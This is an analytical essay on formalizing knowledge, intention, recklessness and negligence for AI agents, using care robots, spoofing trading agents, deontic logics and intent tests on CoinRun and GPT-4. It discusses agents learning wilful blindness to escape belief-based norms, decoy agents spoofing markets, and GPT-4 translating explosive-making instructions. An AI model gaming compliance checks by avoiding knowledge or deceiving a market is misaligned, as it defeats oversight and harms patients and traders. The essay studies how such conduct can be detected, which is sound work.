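Knowledge can also create a duty to act. *The logic of knowledge based obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) describes a physician, Uma, whose neighbour is ill. She has no obligation to treat him until his daughter tells her about the illness. Uma then has an obligation to treat him or perhaps to call in someone else. Grossi and colleagues (2021) later added an operator to a logic of this kind to describe how new information changes a person's obligations.

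Pacuit and colleagues also define a "default obligation", which an agent has as far as it knows. A care robot that sees a prescription for penicillin and a blank patient record might have a default obligation to give the drug. That obligation would lapse if the robot then read that the patient had an allergy to it.

The home-care robot's rule about falls is rather like Uma's duty, since the robot's own fall detection triggers it. A check can easily handle such norms if learning the fact always leaves a log entry. It will not flag a physician who never answers her door and so never learns the fact. Whether she had a duty to find out is a question about negligence.

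Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, build beliefs into the norms themselves. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief, and "deontic" means concerning duty.) They write **F**(*a* | *q*) for "*a* is forbidden given *q*" and B*p* for "the agent believes *p*". Beliefs may be false in this logic, though they may not contradict each other. The condition of a norm may contain beliefs, so a designer can write

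**F**(*give* | B *allergic*),

or "do not give penicillin if you believe that the patient is allergic". The content of a norm, meaning the thing it requires or forbids, may not. She cannot write that the robot must believe something, or must not.

Restricting contents in this way lets Engesser and Ciabattoni reduce much of their reasoning about norms to ordinary propositional logic. It also avoids a paradox that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*, robbers are in a bank, and the guard ought to know that they are robbing it. He can know this only if it is true, and in standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something that ought to be the case also ought to be the case. The logic therefore implies that the bank ought to be robbed. The drawback of the restriction is that a designer cannot state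 a duty to know of the allergy, though she can still state a duty to open the record, because opening it is an action.

The logic also distinguishes believing *p* from being unable to rule it out, written B̂*p*. Engesser and Ciabattoni illustrate this with a self-driving car that has to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches, but must not move right if a cyclist is there. Breaking the first rule carries a penalty of one point, and breaking the second carries a penalty of two. The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist. At worst, the penalty is two points for moving right and one for staying, so given its beliefs, the car should stay. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would carry no penalty, so the best action given the facts differs from the best action given the car's beliefs.

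They rewrite the norms so that the conditions refer only to what the car believes. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Staying is now the best action on either standard. They prove that the two standards agree whenever every condition is about the agent's own beliefs, those beliefs are true, and the agent has settled beliefs about which norms exist. A log of the agent's beliefs and decisions would then be enough to check compliance, if one could obtain it.

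### Whether a norm about belief can replace "knowingly"

Engesser and Ciabattoni have no operator for knowledge and use true belief instead. The norm "if you believe *p*, do not do *a*" might then seem able to replace "do not knowingly do *a*".

For circumstances, such as the patient's allergy, it comes close. Both norms forbid the robot to give penicillin when it correctly believes that the patient is allergic, and neither forbids it when the robot has no such belief. They come apart when the robot wrongly believes that the patient is allergic and gives the drug anyway. It has then violated the norm about belief, but it has not given penicillin to an allergic patient, knowingly or otherwise. The law would treat this as an attempt at most, as it did when Shivpuri delivered harmless powder that he took for a drug. A designer can close the gap by adding the fact to the condition:

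**F**(*give* | *allergic* ∧ B *allergic*).

This change does not affect what the robot decides to do, because a robot that believes the patient is allergic will also believe that the longer condition is met. But an auditor who judges the robot afterwards must now examine the patient as well as the robot's beliefs. The norm also no longer belongs to the class for which Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two standards agree, because its condition contains a fact about the patient.

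Results are harder to formalize because knowingly causing one requires practical certainty that one's conduct will cause it. The condition B(*give* → *death*) is too weak to capture this, since *give* → *death* is false only if the robot gives the drug and the patient survives. Agents in this framework always have correct beliefs about their own decisions, so a robot that gives penicillin and believes *give* → *death* therefore believes only that the patient will die. A norm with this condition would forbid giving penicillin to a patient whom the robot expects to die of cancer within the hour whatever it does, even though a nurse who gave him the drug would not have knowingly killed him.

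The arrow does not express that the death depends on the injection. A designer could add a separate fact, `penicillinWouldKill`, and treat it as a circumstance. This gives the right verdicts, but the logic does not link that fact to the injection or the death, so the designer has to supply a new fact for every pair of action and result and keep them all accurate. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic has operators for counterfactuals and knowledge, so it can express that an agent knows the outcome might have been different if it had acted differently. Logics built on the operator "the agent sees to it that" represent the link between an agent and a result more directly.

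### True beliefs, mistakes and probabilities

True belief is not always knowledge. A robot with a faulty program might mark every third patient as allergic and happen to be right about one of them. Its belief about that patient is true, but it does not know that the patient is allergic, because in other runs it has the same local state and the patient has no allergy. It is less clear that this difference should matter to the law. If a dream convinces a courier that her suitcase contains drugs, and she is right, she seems about as blameworthy as one who has looked inside. Some statutes avoid the problem by covering belief as well as knowledge. The *Model Penal Code*'s offence of receiving stolen property, for instance, covers a person who believes that the property has probably been stolen.

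A more serious problem is that the runs-based definition makes knowledge too hard to attain. Suppose clerks occasionally mix up two patients, so a fourth run is possible in which the record shows an allergy the patient doesn't have. The robot then no longer knows of the allergy even in run 1, although mix-ups may affect only one entry in ten thousand. Since nearly all records are fallible, hardly any agent would count as knowingly giving penicillin to an allergic patient, and the norm would forbid almost nothing.

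The law asks for less than this. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows of a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. A monitor could imitate this rule by attaching a probability to each run and asking whether

P(*allergic* | local state) ≥ *t*

for some threshold *t*. With one wrong entry in ten thousand, the probability in run 1 is 0.9999, which should satisfy any court. The model now has to contain frequencies as well as possibilities, and someone has to choose *t*. The formula also measures how strongly the robot's information supports the allergy, which may differ from the robot's own estimate, and the Code asks about awareness.

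A *mistake of fact* is a false belief about the circumstances of one's act, like the clerk's belief that the minor buying beer was twenty-five. Suppose a records clerk enters the wrong code, so an allergic patient is listed as having no allergies, and the robot gives the patient penicillin. The runs-based definition cannot describe the robot's mistake, because agents can know only what is true. It implies only that the robot does not know of the allergy, which was also the case when the record was blank. Representing the mistake requires a logic of belief, such as Engesser and Ciabattoni's.

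Ignorance and mistake both excuse a robot under a ban on knowingly giving penicillin, but the distinction between them matters for a stricter norm like the rule about cyclists. **F**(*give* | B̂ *allergic*) forbids the drug whenever the robot cannot rule out an allergy. A robot that gives the drug after reading a blank record violates this norm, while one that gives it because it trusts a false entry of "no allergies" complies, since it has no doubts. Whether it should have had doubts is again a question of negligence.

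### Wilful blindness

Suppose the hospital puts a red flag on the cover of a patient's record if the patient has any drug allergy, and nine in ten flagged patients are allergic to penicillin. A robot sees the flag, doesn't open the record, and gives penicillin. Since one flagged patient in ten can safely take the drug, the robot doesn't know of the patient's penicillin allergy on the runs-based definition.

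Lawyers speak of *wilful blindness* when someone suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, and courts often treat this as equivalent to knowledge. The *Model Penal Code* reaches a similar result through its rule about high probability. Odds of nine in ten might well be enough if the robot was aware of them and did not actually believe that this patient was free of the allergy. American federal courts generally also require that the defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The log shows that the robot left the record closed, but its purpose might have been to save time rather than to stay ignorant.

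Norms that depend on belief also give agents a reason to avoid forming the belief. A robot can comply with "do not give penicillin if you believe that the patient is allergic" by withholding the drug from allergic patients, or by never opening a patient's record. Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework rules out the second method by assuming that the agent chooses only its actions and that its beliefs about everything else are settled beforehand. An agent that learns by trial and error isn't restricted in this way, and it could learn to leave records closed if opening them takes time and its training penalises only violations committed knowingly.

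### Consequences that the agent has not worked out

The runs-based definition can also attribute too much knowledge. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* explains that, under this kind of definition, an agent knows roughly everything that follows from its information, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Suppose a record shows an allergy to amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and every patient in *R* with that allergy is allergic to penicillin in general. Under the definition, the robot then knows of the penicillin allergy, even if its program has no list of drug families and could never make the connection. A nurse who failed to make that connection would not be aware of the penicillin allergy in the sense that the *Model Penal Code* requires.

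In a more extreme case, the hospital encrypts its records with the same key in every run, so each encrypted record corresponds to exactly one readable record. A robot that has received only the encrypted record still "knows" of the allergy, although it might need centuries to decipher the file.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's operator for belief has the same feature, since their agents believe every logical consequence of what they believe. Their agents also always know what they do and do not believe. Engesser and Ciabattoni call this second assumption controversial, but defend it for artificial agents that have full access to a consistent store of beliefs and can reason perfectly about it. That may be reasonable for a small database of rules, but it is much less plausible for an agent that has to search thousands of pages and may stop before it finds the relevant one.

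A monitor that assumed perfect reasoning would flag an agent for knowing something it had merely failed to work out, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge. The designer could instead count as knowledge only the conclusions the robot has stored, so that it knows of the penicillin allergy once its memory contains an entry saying so. But a robot that never looked up which drugs are penicillins would then never count as knowingly giving one to a patient with an amoxicillin allergy, however many records of amoxicillin allergies it had read.

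## Intention: aims, means and side effects

An agent can know that its action will have a certain result without aiming at that result. The care robot's memory might show that it knew of a penicillin allergy, but a court would need other evidence to establish the purpose of the injection. Offences such as spoofing depend on the agent's purpose.

### Kinds of intention in criminal law

An agent has *direct intent* when it acts in order to bring about a result. The result need not be likely. A marksman who fires at a target from a mile away intends to hit it even if he expects to miss; otherwise, people could attempt long shots with impunity. The agent also need not want the result for its own sake. In *R v Mohan* (1976), an English judge described the intent needed for an attempt as a decision to bring about the offence as far as the accused could, whether or not he desired that consequence.

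Direct intent covers means as well as ends. In a 1960 English case, a defendant named Smith bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption. He had still intended to corrupt a public official, since that was his means of exposing corruption.

*Oblique intent* concerns side effects. The Law Commission for England and Wales gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows that the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, though killing them is not his purpose. That knowledge can be enough for murder. Under the direction from *R v Woollin* (1999), jurors may infer the necessary intention only if they are sure that the defendant's actions were virtually certain to cause death or serious injury, and that he realised this.

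*Ulterior intent* is an intention to do or cause something later. Someone who possesses prohibited drugs with intent to supply them commits the offence before supplying anyone. Similarly, a trader commits spoofing by placing an order with intent to cancel it before it is executed.

An intention about the future can also be conditional. In *Holloway v. United States*, an accused carjacker argued that he lacked the intent the offence required because he had threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. The *Model Penal Code* also accepts a conditional purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the offence is meant to prevent. For example, a woman who takes a coat from a hook, meaning to keep it only if it is hers, does not intend to steal.

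The legal scholar John Child adds that we have to ask what the agent's state of mind will be when the condition arises. For example, two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. They have planned something reckless if the shooter will fire without knowing whether it is a person, but a murder if he will fire even after recognising a person.

### Desire, prediction and plan

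English judges have mostly left juries to decide what "intent" means. Computer scientists still have no agreed formal definition either, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell". Much of the work on artificial agents starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intentions by the role they play in an agent's later thinking and behaviour.

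Someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow has the problem of getting a ticket. She can want to be in both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow, but she can't consistently intend to fly to both. If the airline cancels her flight, she will look for another, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following Bratman, describes as tracking the success of one's attempts. The primer also points out that people often intend to exercise without wanting to, and that an agent need not intend all the side effects it expects.

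Tracking separates an intention from a prediction. The quoting agent's owner expects it to cancel most of its orders, but the agent does nothing to bring this about, whereas the decoy agent withdraws an order whenever a buyer comes close. A plan is an intention only if the agent adopts it. Tummala and Inclezan's self-driving agent can compare several routes, but it intends to take only the one it chooses. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in 1990 as "choice with commitment".

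### Ashton's definitions

Ashton, who coined the term "why-crimes", took his definitions of intent from criminal law so that courts could apply them to a self-taught algorithm. In his definition, an agent directly intends a result *x* by performing an action *a* if it meets four conditions.

1. *Free agency.* The agent could have chosen a different action.
2. *Knowledge.* The agent is capable of observing or inferring *x*.
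3. *Foreseeable causality.* By the agent's own current estimate, *a* can cause *x*.
4. *Aim.* The agent aims at or desires *x*.

Despite its name, the knowledge condition requires only that the agent could detect the result. A trading agent that cannot tell whether its orders have been cancelled therefore cannot intend to cancel them. Because the third condition is worded with "can", it covers the distant marksman. It also uses the agent's own estimate, so a man who stabs a corpse he takes for a sleeping enemy can intend to kill. None of the conditions requires the agent to succeed.

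The definition depends mostly on the fourth condition, and Ashton admits that definitions of intent often just move the ambiguity to another word. For agents with no component that assigns a value to each outcome, he offers a counterfactual version. The agent aims at *x* if it would choose a different action in a world where *a* could not bring *x* about.

Means have a separate definition. If the agent directly intends *y*, and its actions cause an intermediate result *x* without which *y* could not occur, the agent also intends *x*. Ashton illustrates this with a video recommender that learns to keep people watching by showing them distressing clips. If users keep watching only because they are distressed, the recommender intends their distress. If distress is a nearly certain by-product of whatever keeps them watching, the recommender intends it only obliquely, even though the clips and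 viewing figures could be the same in both cases.

To obliquely intend a result *x*, an agent must directly intend some result *y* and think it almost certain that *x* will follow from its action, either alone or together with *y*. The exception is when *y* is the opposite of *x*. For example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. If the patient dies, the surgeon has not obliquely intended the death, because it was trying to save the patient.

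An agent has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend *x* by performing some action, and it is already committed to performing that action if the situation arises. A deployed agent that no longer learns has this commitment built in, because its program fixes its response to every state it may meet. Ashton draws the odd conclusion that merely deploying an agent with a criminal ulterior intent might already be an offence under English attempts law.

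### Certainty if the purpose succeeds

If the aircraft bomber's device has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the deaths are very unlikely. He therefore does not cause them knowingly under the *Model Penal Code*, which requires him to be aware that they are practically certain. But if he achieves his aim of collecting the insurance money, everyone on board will have died.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, follows a Law Commission draft that asks what would happen if the person were "to succeed in his purpose". Write P*ₐ* for the agent's probabilities when it performs *a*, and *C* for a threshold close to 1. A side effect *x* of an action that aims at *y* is obliquely intended if

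P*ₐ*(*x*) > *C* or P*ₐ*(*x* | *y*) > *C*.

For the unreliable bomb, the first probability is 0.015 and the second is 1, so the bomber obliquely intends the deaths. This is consistent with the rule about long shots, under which an assassin who plants the same bomb to kill a passenger intends to kill however poor the device is. It would be strange if the insurance fraudster benefited from the bomb's unreliability when the assassin does not. In a homicide case, the fraudster could still be convicted under the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on extreme indifference to human life. The difference matters more for offences that require knowledge and have no such alternative.

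The formula is also too broad because it includes side effects that the action did not cause. A gambler bets that a ship caught in a storm will sink. He intends to win, and if he wins, the crew will almost certainly have drowned. P*ₐ*(*x* | *y*) is therefore close to 1, and under the formula he obliquely intends the drownings, although his bet made no difference to the ship. Ashton's verbal definition avoids this because it requires the action, alone or together with the intended result, to *cause* the side effect. A program would need an extra condition for causation, for example that the crew would probably have survived if he had not placed the bet.

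### Testing the two trading agents

The quoting agent and the decoy agent left identical logs, each with 96 large offers placed and then cancelled. Both agents meet Ashton's first three conditions for intending those cancellations, because each could have refrained from placing the offers, can observe a cancellation, and can foresee one. Whether each agent intended the cancellations therefore depends on whether cancelling was its aim.

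Suppose the exchange switches off its cancel function, so that every order stands until somebody accepts it or the session ends. The decoy agent would stop placing large offers, because a buyer might accept them, so it was aiming to cancel according to the counterfactual version of aim. But the quoting agent, unable to withdraw stale offers, might well stop placing its usual offers too, and instead quote smaller amounts, ask higher prices or leave the market. The test would then also class the honest market maker as intending to cancel, which would make it a spoofer under the Dodd-Frank definition.

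This version of the test wrongly classifies a safeguard as an aim. A cautious driver might refuse to drive a car whose airbags could not inflate, but she does not drive in order to inflate them.

Part of the trouble is that cancellation can become impossible in more than one way. Suppose instead that somebody accepts every offer in full the instant it appears. Agents then have no time to cancel, but their offers also have no time to go stale. The quoting agent would still place offers until it had sold as many contracts as its owner wanted to sell. The decoy agent would not place its offers, because doing so would sell fifty contracts when it is trying to buy twenty. This version separates the two agents correctly, but Ashton's definition does not specify which way of making cancellation impossible to use.

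A simpler test comes from Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law cited in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025). Under Duff's "test of failure", an agent intends an effect if, when she acts, she would consider the action a failure without it. A sale is the purpose of the quoting agent's offers, but if a buyer accepts one of the decoy agent's, that agent has sold contracts it was trying to buy, at a price it had pushed down. Ashton reasons this way about a trading bot, asking whether it would be "disappointed" if someone traded against its order before it could cancel.

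Whether an agent wanted a sale can depend on the time considered. If the price jumps and a buyer accepts the quoting agent's offer before the agent can withdraw it, the sale loses money. By then the agent would have preferred to cancel, but it would have welcomed a sale when it placed the offer.

Ashton and Franklin suggest a way to apply such a test to agents that learn by trial and error without any model of the world. These agents cannot predict the results of their actions, but many have a *value function*, which estimates the future reward from each state. An auditor could compare the estimates for the states after a sale and after a cancellation. But the method may be least reliable in the cases where it is most needed. Hardly any of Coscia's large orders traded, so an agent with a similar record would have had little experience from which to learn what such a trade was worth.

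Taken literally, Ashton's definition of ulterior intent also fails to protect the market maker. The quoting agent can foresee that its estimate will change and that it would then intend to cancel, and its program commits it to cancelling. The *Model Penal Code*'s rule on conditional purpose does protect the market maker. Anyone may accept the offer until the estimate changes, so the condition removes the deception that the ban is meant to prevent. The decoy agent's conditions don't remove that deception, because one of them is that a buyer has come close to accepting. But to apply this rule, a program would need a description of the harm the statute was meant to prevent.

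### Intention in causal models

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use *causal models*, sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Their counterfactual test is whether the agent would still have reason to act if the result were guaranteed, whereas Ashton's test supposes that the result is impossible.

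The agent has a probability for each way the world might be and a *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is by its own standards. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a*, and let REF(*a*) be a *reference set* of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a set of variables **O** by doing *a* if some set **O**′ that contains **O** satisfies

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with **O**′ fixed at the values that *a* would give it),

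where the maximum is over every *a*′ in REF(*a*), and no smaller part of **O**′ satisfies this condition.

Ashton applies the definition to the aircraft bomber, whose alternative is to go shopping. In this example, the bomber's utility is 100 for the insurance payout, 1 for the shopping trip and some negative number for the deaths. If that number is −20, a bomb that is sure to work has a utility of 80 for the bomber.

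| What happens whatever he does | Value of going shopping | Is it at least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The payout | 101 | Yes |
| The explosion, with the payout and deaths it causes | 81 | Yes |
| The deaths alone | −19 | No |

He therefore intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths, and this matches the usual legal view of direct intent. Ashton proposed his formula for oblique intent to cover the deaths.

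The larger set **O**′ handles people who act for several reasons. Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing the deaths separately would therefore imply that he intends neither. Testing them together shows that he intends both, because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if both were going to die anyway.

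The reference set also affects which outcomes count as intended. Suppose a man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both outcomes. If the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would.

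Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a *particular* value of a variable only if no other value it considers possible would be better on average. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) objects with the example of a recommender whose reward depends on viewing time. Its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the recommender's best possible outcome but is outside its control. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep.

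Ward and colleagues instead define intention relative to *settings*, each of which fixes everything the agent's decision does not determine. They compare the agent's policy with an alternative, and suppose that the result is guaranteed in just enough settings to make the alternative as good. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause a result only if, in its own model of the world, its decision actually caused that result.

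This helps distinguish the trading agents. The alternative to each agent's policy is to place the same offers and leave them in the market. The quoting agent gains from cancelling only in settings where the price changes before a buyer arrives. If its offers were sure to go unfilled in those settings, it would have no reason to cancel, so it intends to avoid a sale only when its price is out of date. The decoy agent would have no reason to cancel only if its offers were sure to go unfilled in every setting where a buyer would have accepted, including those where the price had not moved.

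The distinction disappears if one compares placing the large offers with placing none, because neither agent then intends the cancellations. The decoy agent places its offers to lower the price, and a guaranteed cancellation would not lower it. Neither agent intentionally avoids a sale during the hour in the logs either, because no buyer came near and the offers would have gone unfilled anyway. For spoofing, it is enough that the trader has the intention when placing the order, so a court would have to consider all the settings that the agent thought possible at that time.

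### Behavioural tests on a game player and GPT-4

The definition above depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to read from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural* intention. An observer changes the environment so that a result will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the policy changes, the result was at least part of the agent's reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the first when the agent responds optimally to every such change and changes its policy only for a strictly higher utility.

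They first apply it to experiments that other researchers had run on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. A log of either agent in the original level would show it running to the right and collecting the coin.

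Their other tests use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

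Each of these demonstrations uses a single exchange, and Ward and colleagues do not report how often the model changed its answer. Language models can answer differently when the wording changes slightly, or even when the same prompt is repeated. To show that the guarantee changed the answer, researchers would have to run each prompt many times and compare the results with those from prompts that changed the wording as much but guaranteed nothing.

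One of their own examples shows why such controls are needed. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. They compare this to an old philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. Or GPT-4 may have made the connection from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless. A further prompt could name C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that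 too, the name rather than the guarantee probably caused the first refusal.

Even a well-controlled test covers only the situations that the observer tries. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides an agent's actions, and derive theoretical bounds on how well those actions can be predicted in new environments from behavioural data alone. A trading agent might therefore pass every test in a simulator while its intentions in the real market remain uncertain.

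*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's definition to the design of a system. A result is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This would work for Coscia's programs, which a programmer built to Coscia's specification. It is less useful for an agent that discovers spoofing while its designers want only profit, because spoofing is not why they built it as they did.

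### How finely a result must be described

A defendant might say that he meant to blow his victim to pieces but not to kill him. Few people would accept this, but anyone defining intention needs a reason to reject it. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can divert it on to a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. Suppose a model has separate variables for the hit, the man's death and the trolley stopping, and the hit causes the other two. The agent then intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the agent would still need to divert the trolley even if he were going to die anyway. If a model of the same case has only a single variable for his death, which stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him.

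They suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The answer then depends on how the agent divides up the world, which is reasonable for a mental state. But it would also favour an agent with a more detailed model. Knowing how people survive collisions should not give a surgeon a better defence than anyone else.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues against avoiding the problem by treating results that always go together as one result. If agents intended everything they knew to be equivalent to what they intended, foreseen side effects could count as intended. An insurance fraudster who knew that he would collect if and only if the passengers died would intend their deaths, and the distinction between aims and side effects would disappear. Causal models preserve the distinction because one can guarantee the payout in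 the model without the deaths, even if this could never happen in practice.

In a murder case, a court can rely on oblique intent. The agent who diverts the trolley knows that the man is virtually certain to die if it hits him, so the court need not decide whether his death was part of the plan. For an offence that requires a purpose, the court would still have to decide this.

Whether the decoy agent counts as intending to cancel its large offers depends partly on which variables the model contains. The agent needs nobody to accept the offers, and cancelling them is one way to ensure this. If the model contains only a variable for "unfilled", the agent intends its offers to go unfilled, but we can't conclude anything about whether it intends to cancel them. If the model also contains "cancelled", the agent intends the cancellation as a means in settings where a buyer would otherwise accept.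 An agent could mislead the market just as much without intending to cancel anything, by placing its decoys where buyers were unlikely to reach them and letting them expire at the end of the session.

The exception for results that the agent is trying to prevent raises the same problem. A father throws his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. If the result is described as "serious harm", he was trying to prevent it, and the exception applies. If it is described as "broken legs", he was not trying to prevent it, so under Ashton's definition he obliquely intended it.

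A designer could take the description from the norm itself. A ban on causing serious harm would get a variable for serious harm, and a ban on cancelling would get one for cancellation. The choice would then at least be public and the same for every defendant. But the agent's model may have no variable that matches the statute's words, so someone would have to decide which of its internal distinctions counts as "harm" or "cancellation".

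## Recklessness, negligence and foreseeability

An agent can do serious harm without intending or expecting it. Suppose the care robot gives penicillin to a patient whose record doesn't mention allergies, and she has a severe reaction. The robot neither wanted this nor knew it would happen, but a court could still ask whether the robot had been reckless or negligent.

### What the two tests ask

The *Model Penal Code* builds both tests from the same parts.

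| Part | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Substantial and unjustifiable (objective) | The same |
| Awareness | The actor consciously disregards the risk (subjective) | The actor should be aware of the risk (objective) |
| What the court takes into account | The nature and purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances known to the actor (partly subjective) | The same |
| The standard | Disregarding the risk is a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the actor's situation (objective) | Failing to perceive the risk is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the actor's situation (objective) |

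A risk can be substantial and still justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's Reporter, who says that someone with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. A man who loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a friend for fun creates a risk of about 17 per cent. The surgeon's risk may be higher, in which case a check that uses only a probability threshold can't flag the gunman without also flagging the surgeon.

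The Code's wording also leaves some doubt about what a reckless person must be aware of. A surgeon who overrates her own skill might attempt an operation that none of her colleagues would risk, aware of the danger but believing that it is justified. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Third Draft of Report 2* separates awareness from justification by requiring that the person be aware of a substantial risk and that her conduct grossly deviate from reasonable care. On this version, the surgeon's belief that the risk is justified would not protect her. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard* similarly criticises American offences of creating a risk for conflating whether the law forbids the risk with whether the person's disregard of it deserves condemnation. Someone who writes a compliance check has a practical reason to separate these questions, since the first concerns the conduct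 and the second concerns the agent.

### Comparing the agent with one that did not act

The two trading agents with identical logs had different aims, so an investigator who could read their internal workings might have told them apart. But she could know everything about an agent and still not know whether it was negligent. The log of the van in New Hampshire shows that it was driving at forty miles an hour into a low sun. Whether that was careless depends on how fast a reasonable driver would have gone, which the log does not record.

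An agent was careless exactly when it did something that no reasonable agent with the same information would have done.

A detailed enough trace can contain both *i* and *a*. The argument from identical traces then doesn't rule out a correct check, because two runs with the same information and the same action deserve the same verdict. But somebody has to supply S, which cannot be found with better sensors or access to the agent's memory. For criminal negligence, that person also needs a measure of how far *a* lies from S(*i*), since only a gross deviation counts. *i* must also include the agent's purpose, since a van taking a dying passenger to hospital may reasonably go faster than one that is merely late.

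### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to express the reasonable person's reasoning in algebra concerns the sinking of a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

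Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Suppose that testing a patient for a penicillin allergy costs £50 in staff time and delay, that a severe reaction does £200,000 worth of harm, and that one patient in a thousand with a blank record would have such a reaction. The burden of testing (B) is then £50, and the expected harm from not testing (P × L) is 0.001 × £200,000 = £200. Because the test costs less than the expected harm, a robot that skips it is careless. It would not be careless if fewer than one patient in 4,000 were at risk, because the expected harm would then be less than £50.

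This calculation assumes that the test catches every allergy. Strictly, P should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. A test that caught only one dangerous allergy in five would save £40 per patient on average, and the robot could reasonably skip it.

Hand's formula belongs to the civil law of compensation and has no threshold for a *gross* deviation. The allergy test is worth four times what it costs, but that ratio does not determine whether leaving it out is a crime. English law has a comparable offence, gross negligence manslaughter, which requires conduct that is "truly exceptionally bad". Lord Mackay, quoted by the Court of Appeal (2019), thought that specifying the required degree of badness more closely would probably achieve only "a spurious precision".

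### Whose probability counts

Hand did not need to say whose estimate of P he meant, but for the robot the choice of estimate can decide the case. Suppose the robot's program contains an old figure for the risk, while the robot's own treatment history supports a higher one. The hospital's incident register, which the robot hasn't opened, would support a still higher figure, because a software update has deleted some patients' allergy records. The true rate is even higher, since staff do not report every reaction.

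| Source of P | P | P × L | Is skipping a £50 test careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own estimate | 0.0001 | £20 | No |
| What a reasonable agent would infer from the robot's information | 0.0002 | £40 | No |
| What a reasonable inquiry would have shown | 0.001 | £200 | Yes |
| The true rate | 0.003 | £600 | Yes |

Judging negligence by the agent's own estimate of the risk would excuse the fault that negligence is meant to cover. A driver who thinks he is safe at ninety miles an hour would count as careful. His estimate does matter for recklessness, which requires that he was aware of the risk.

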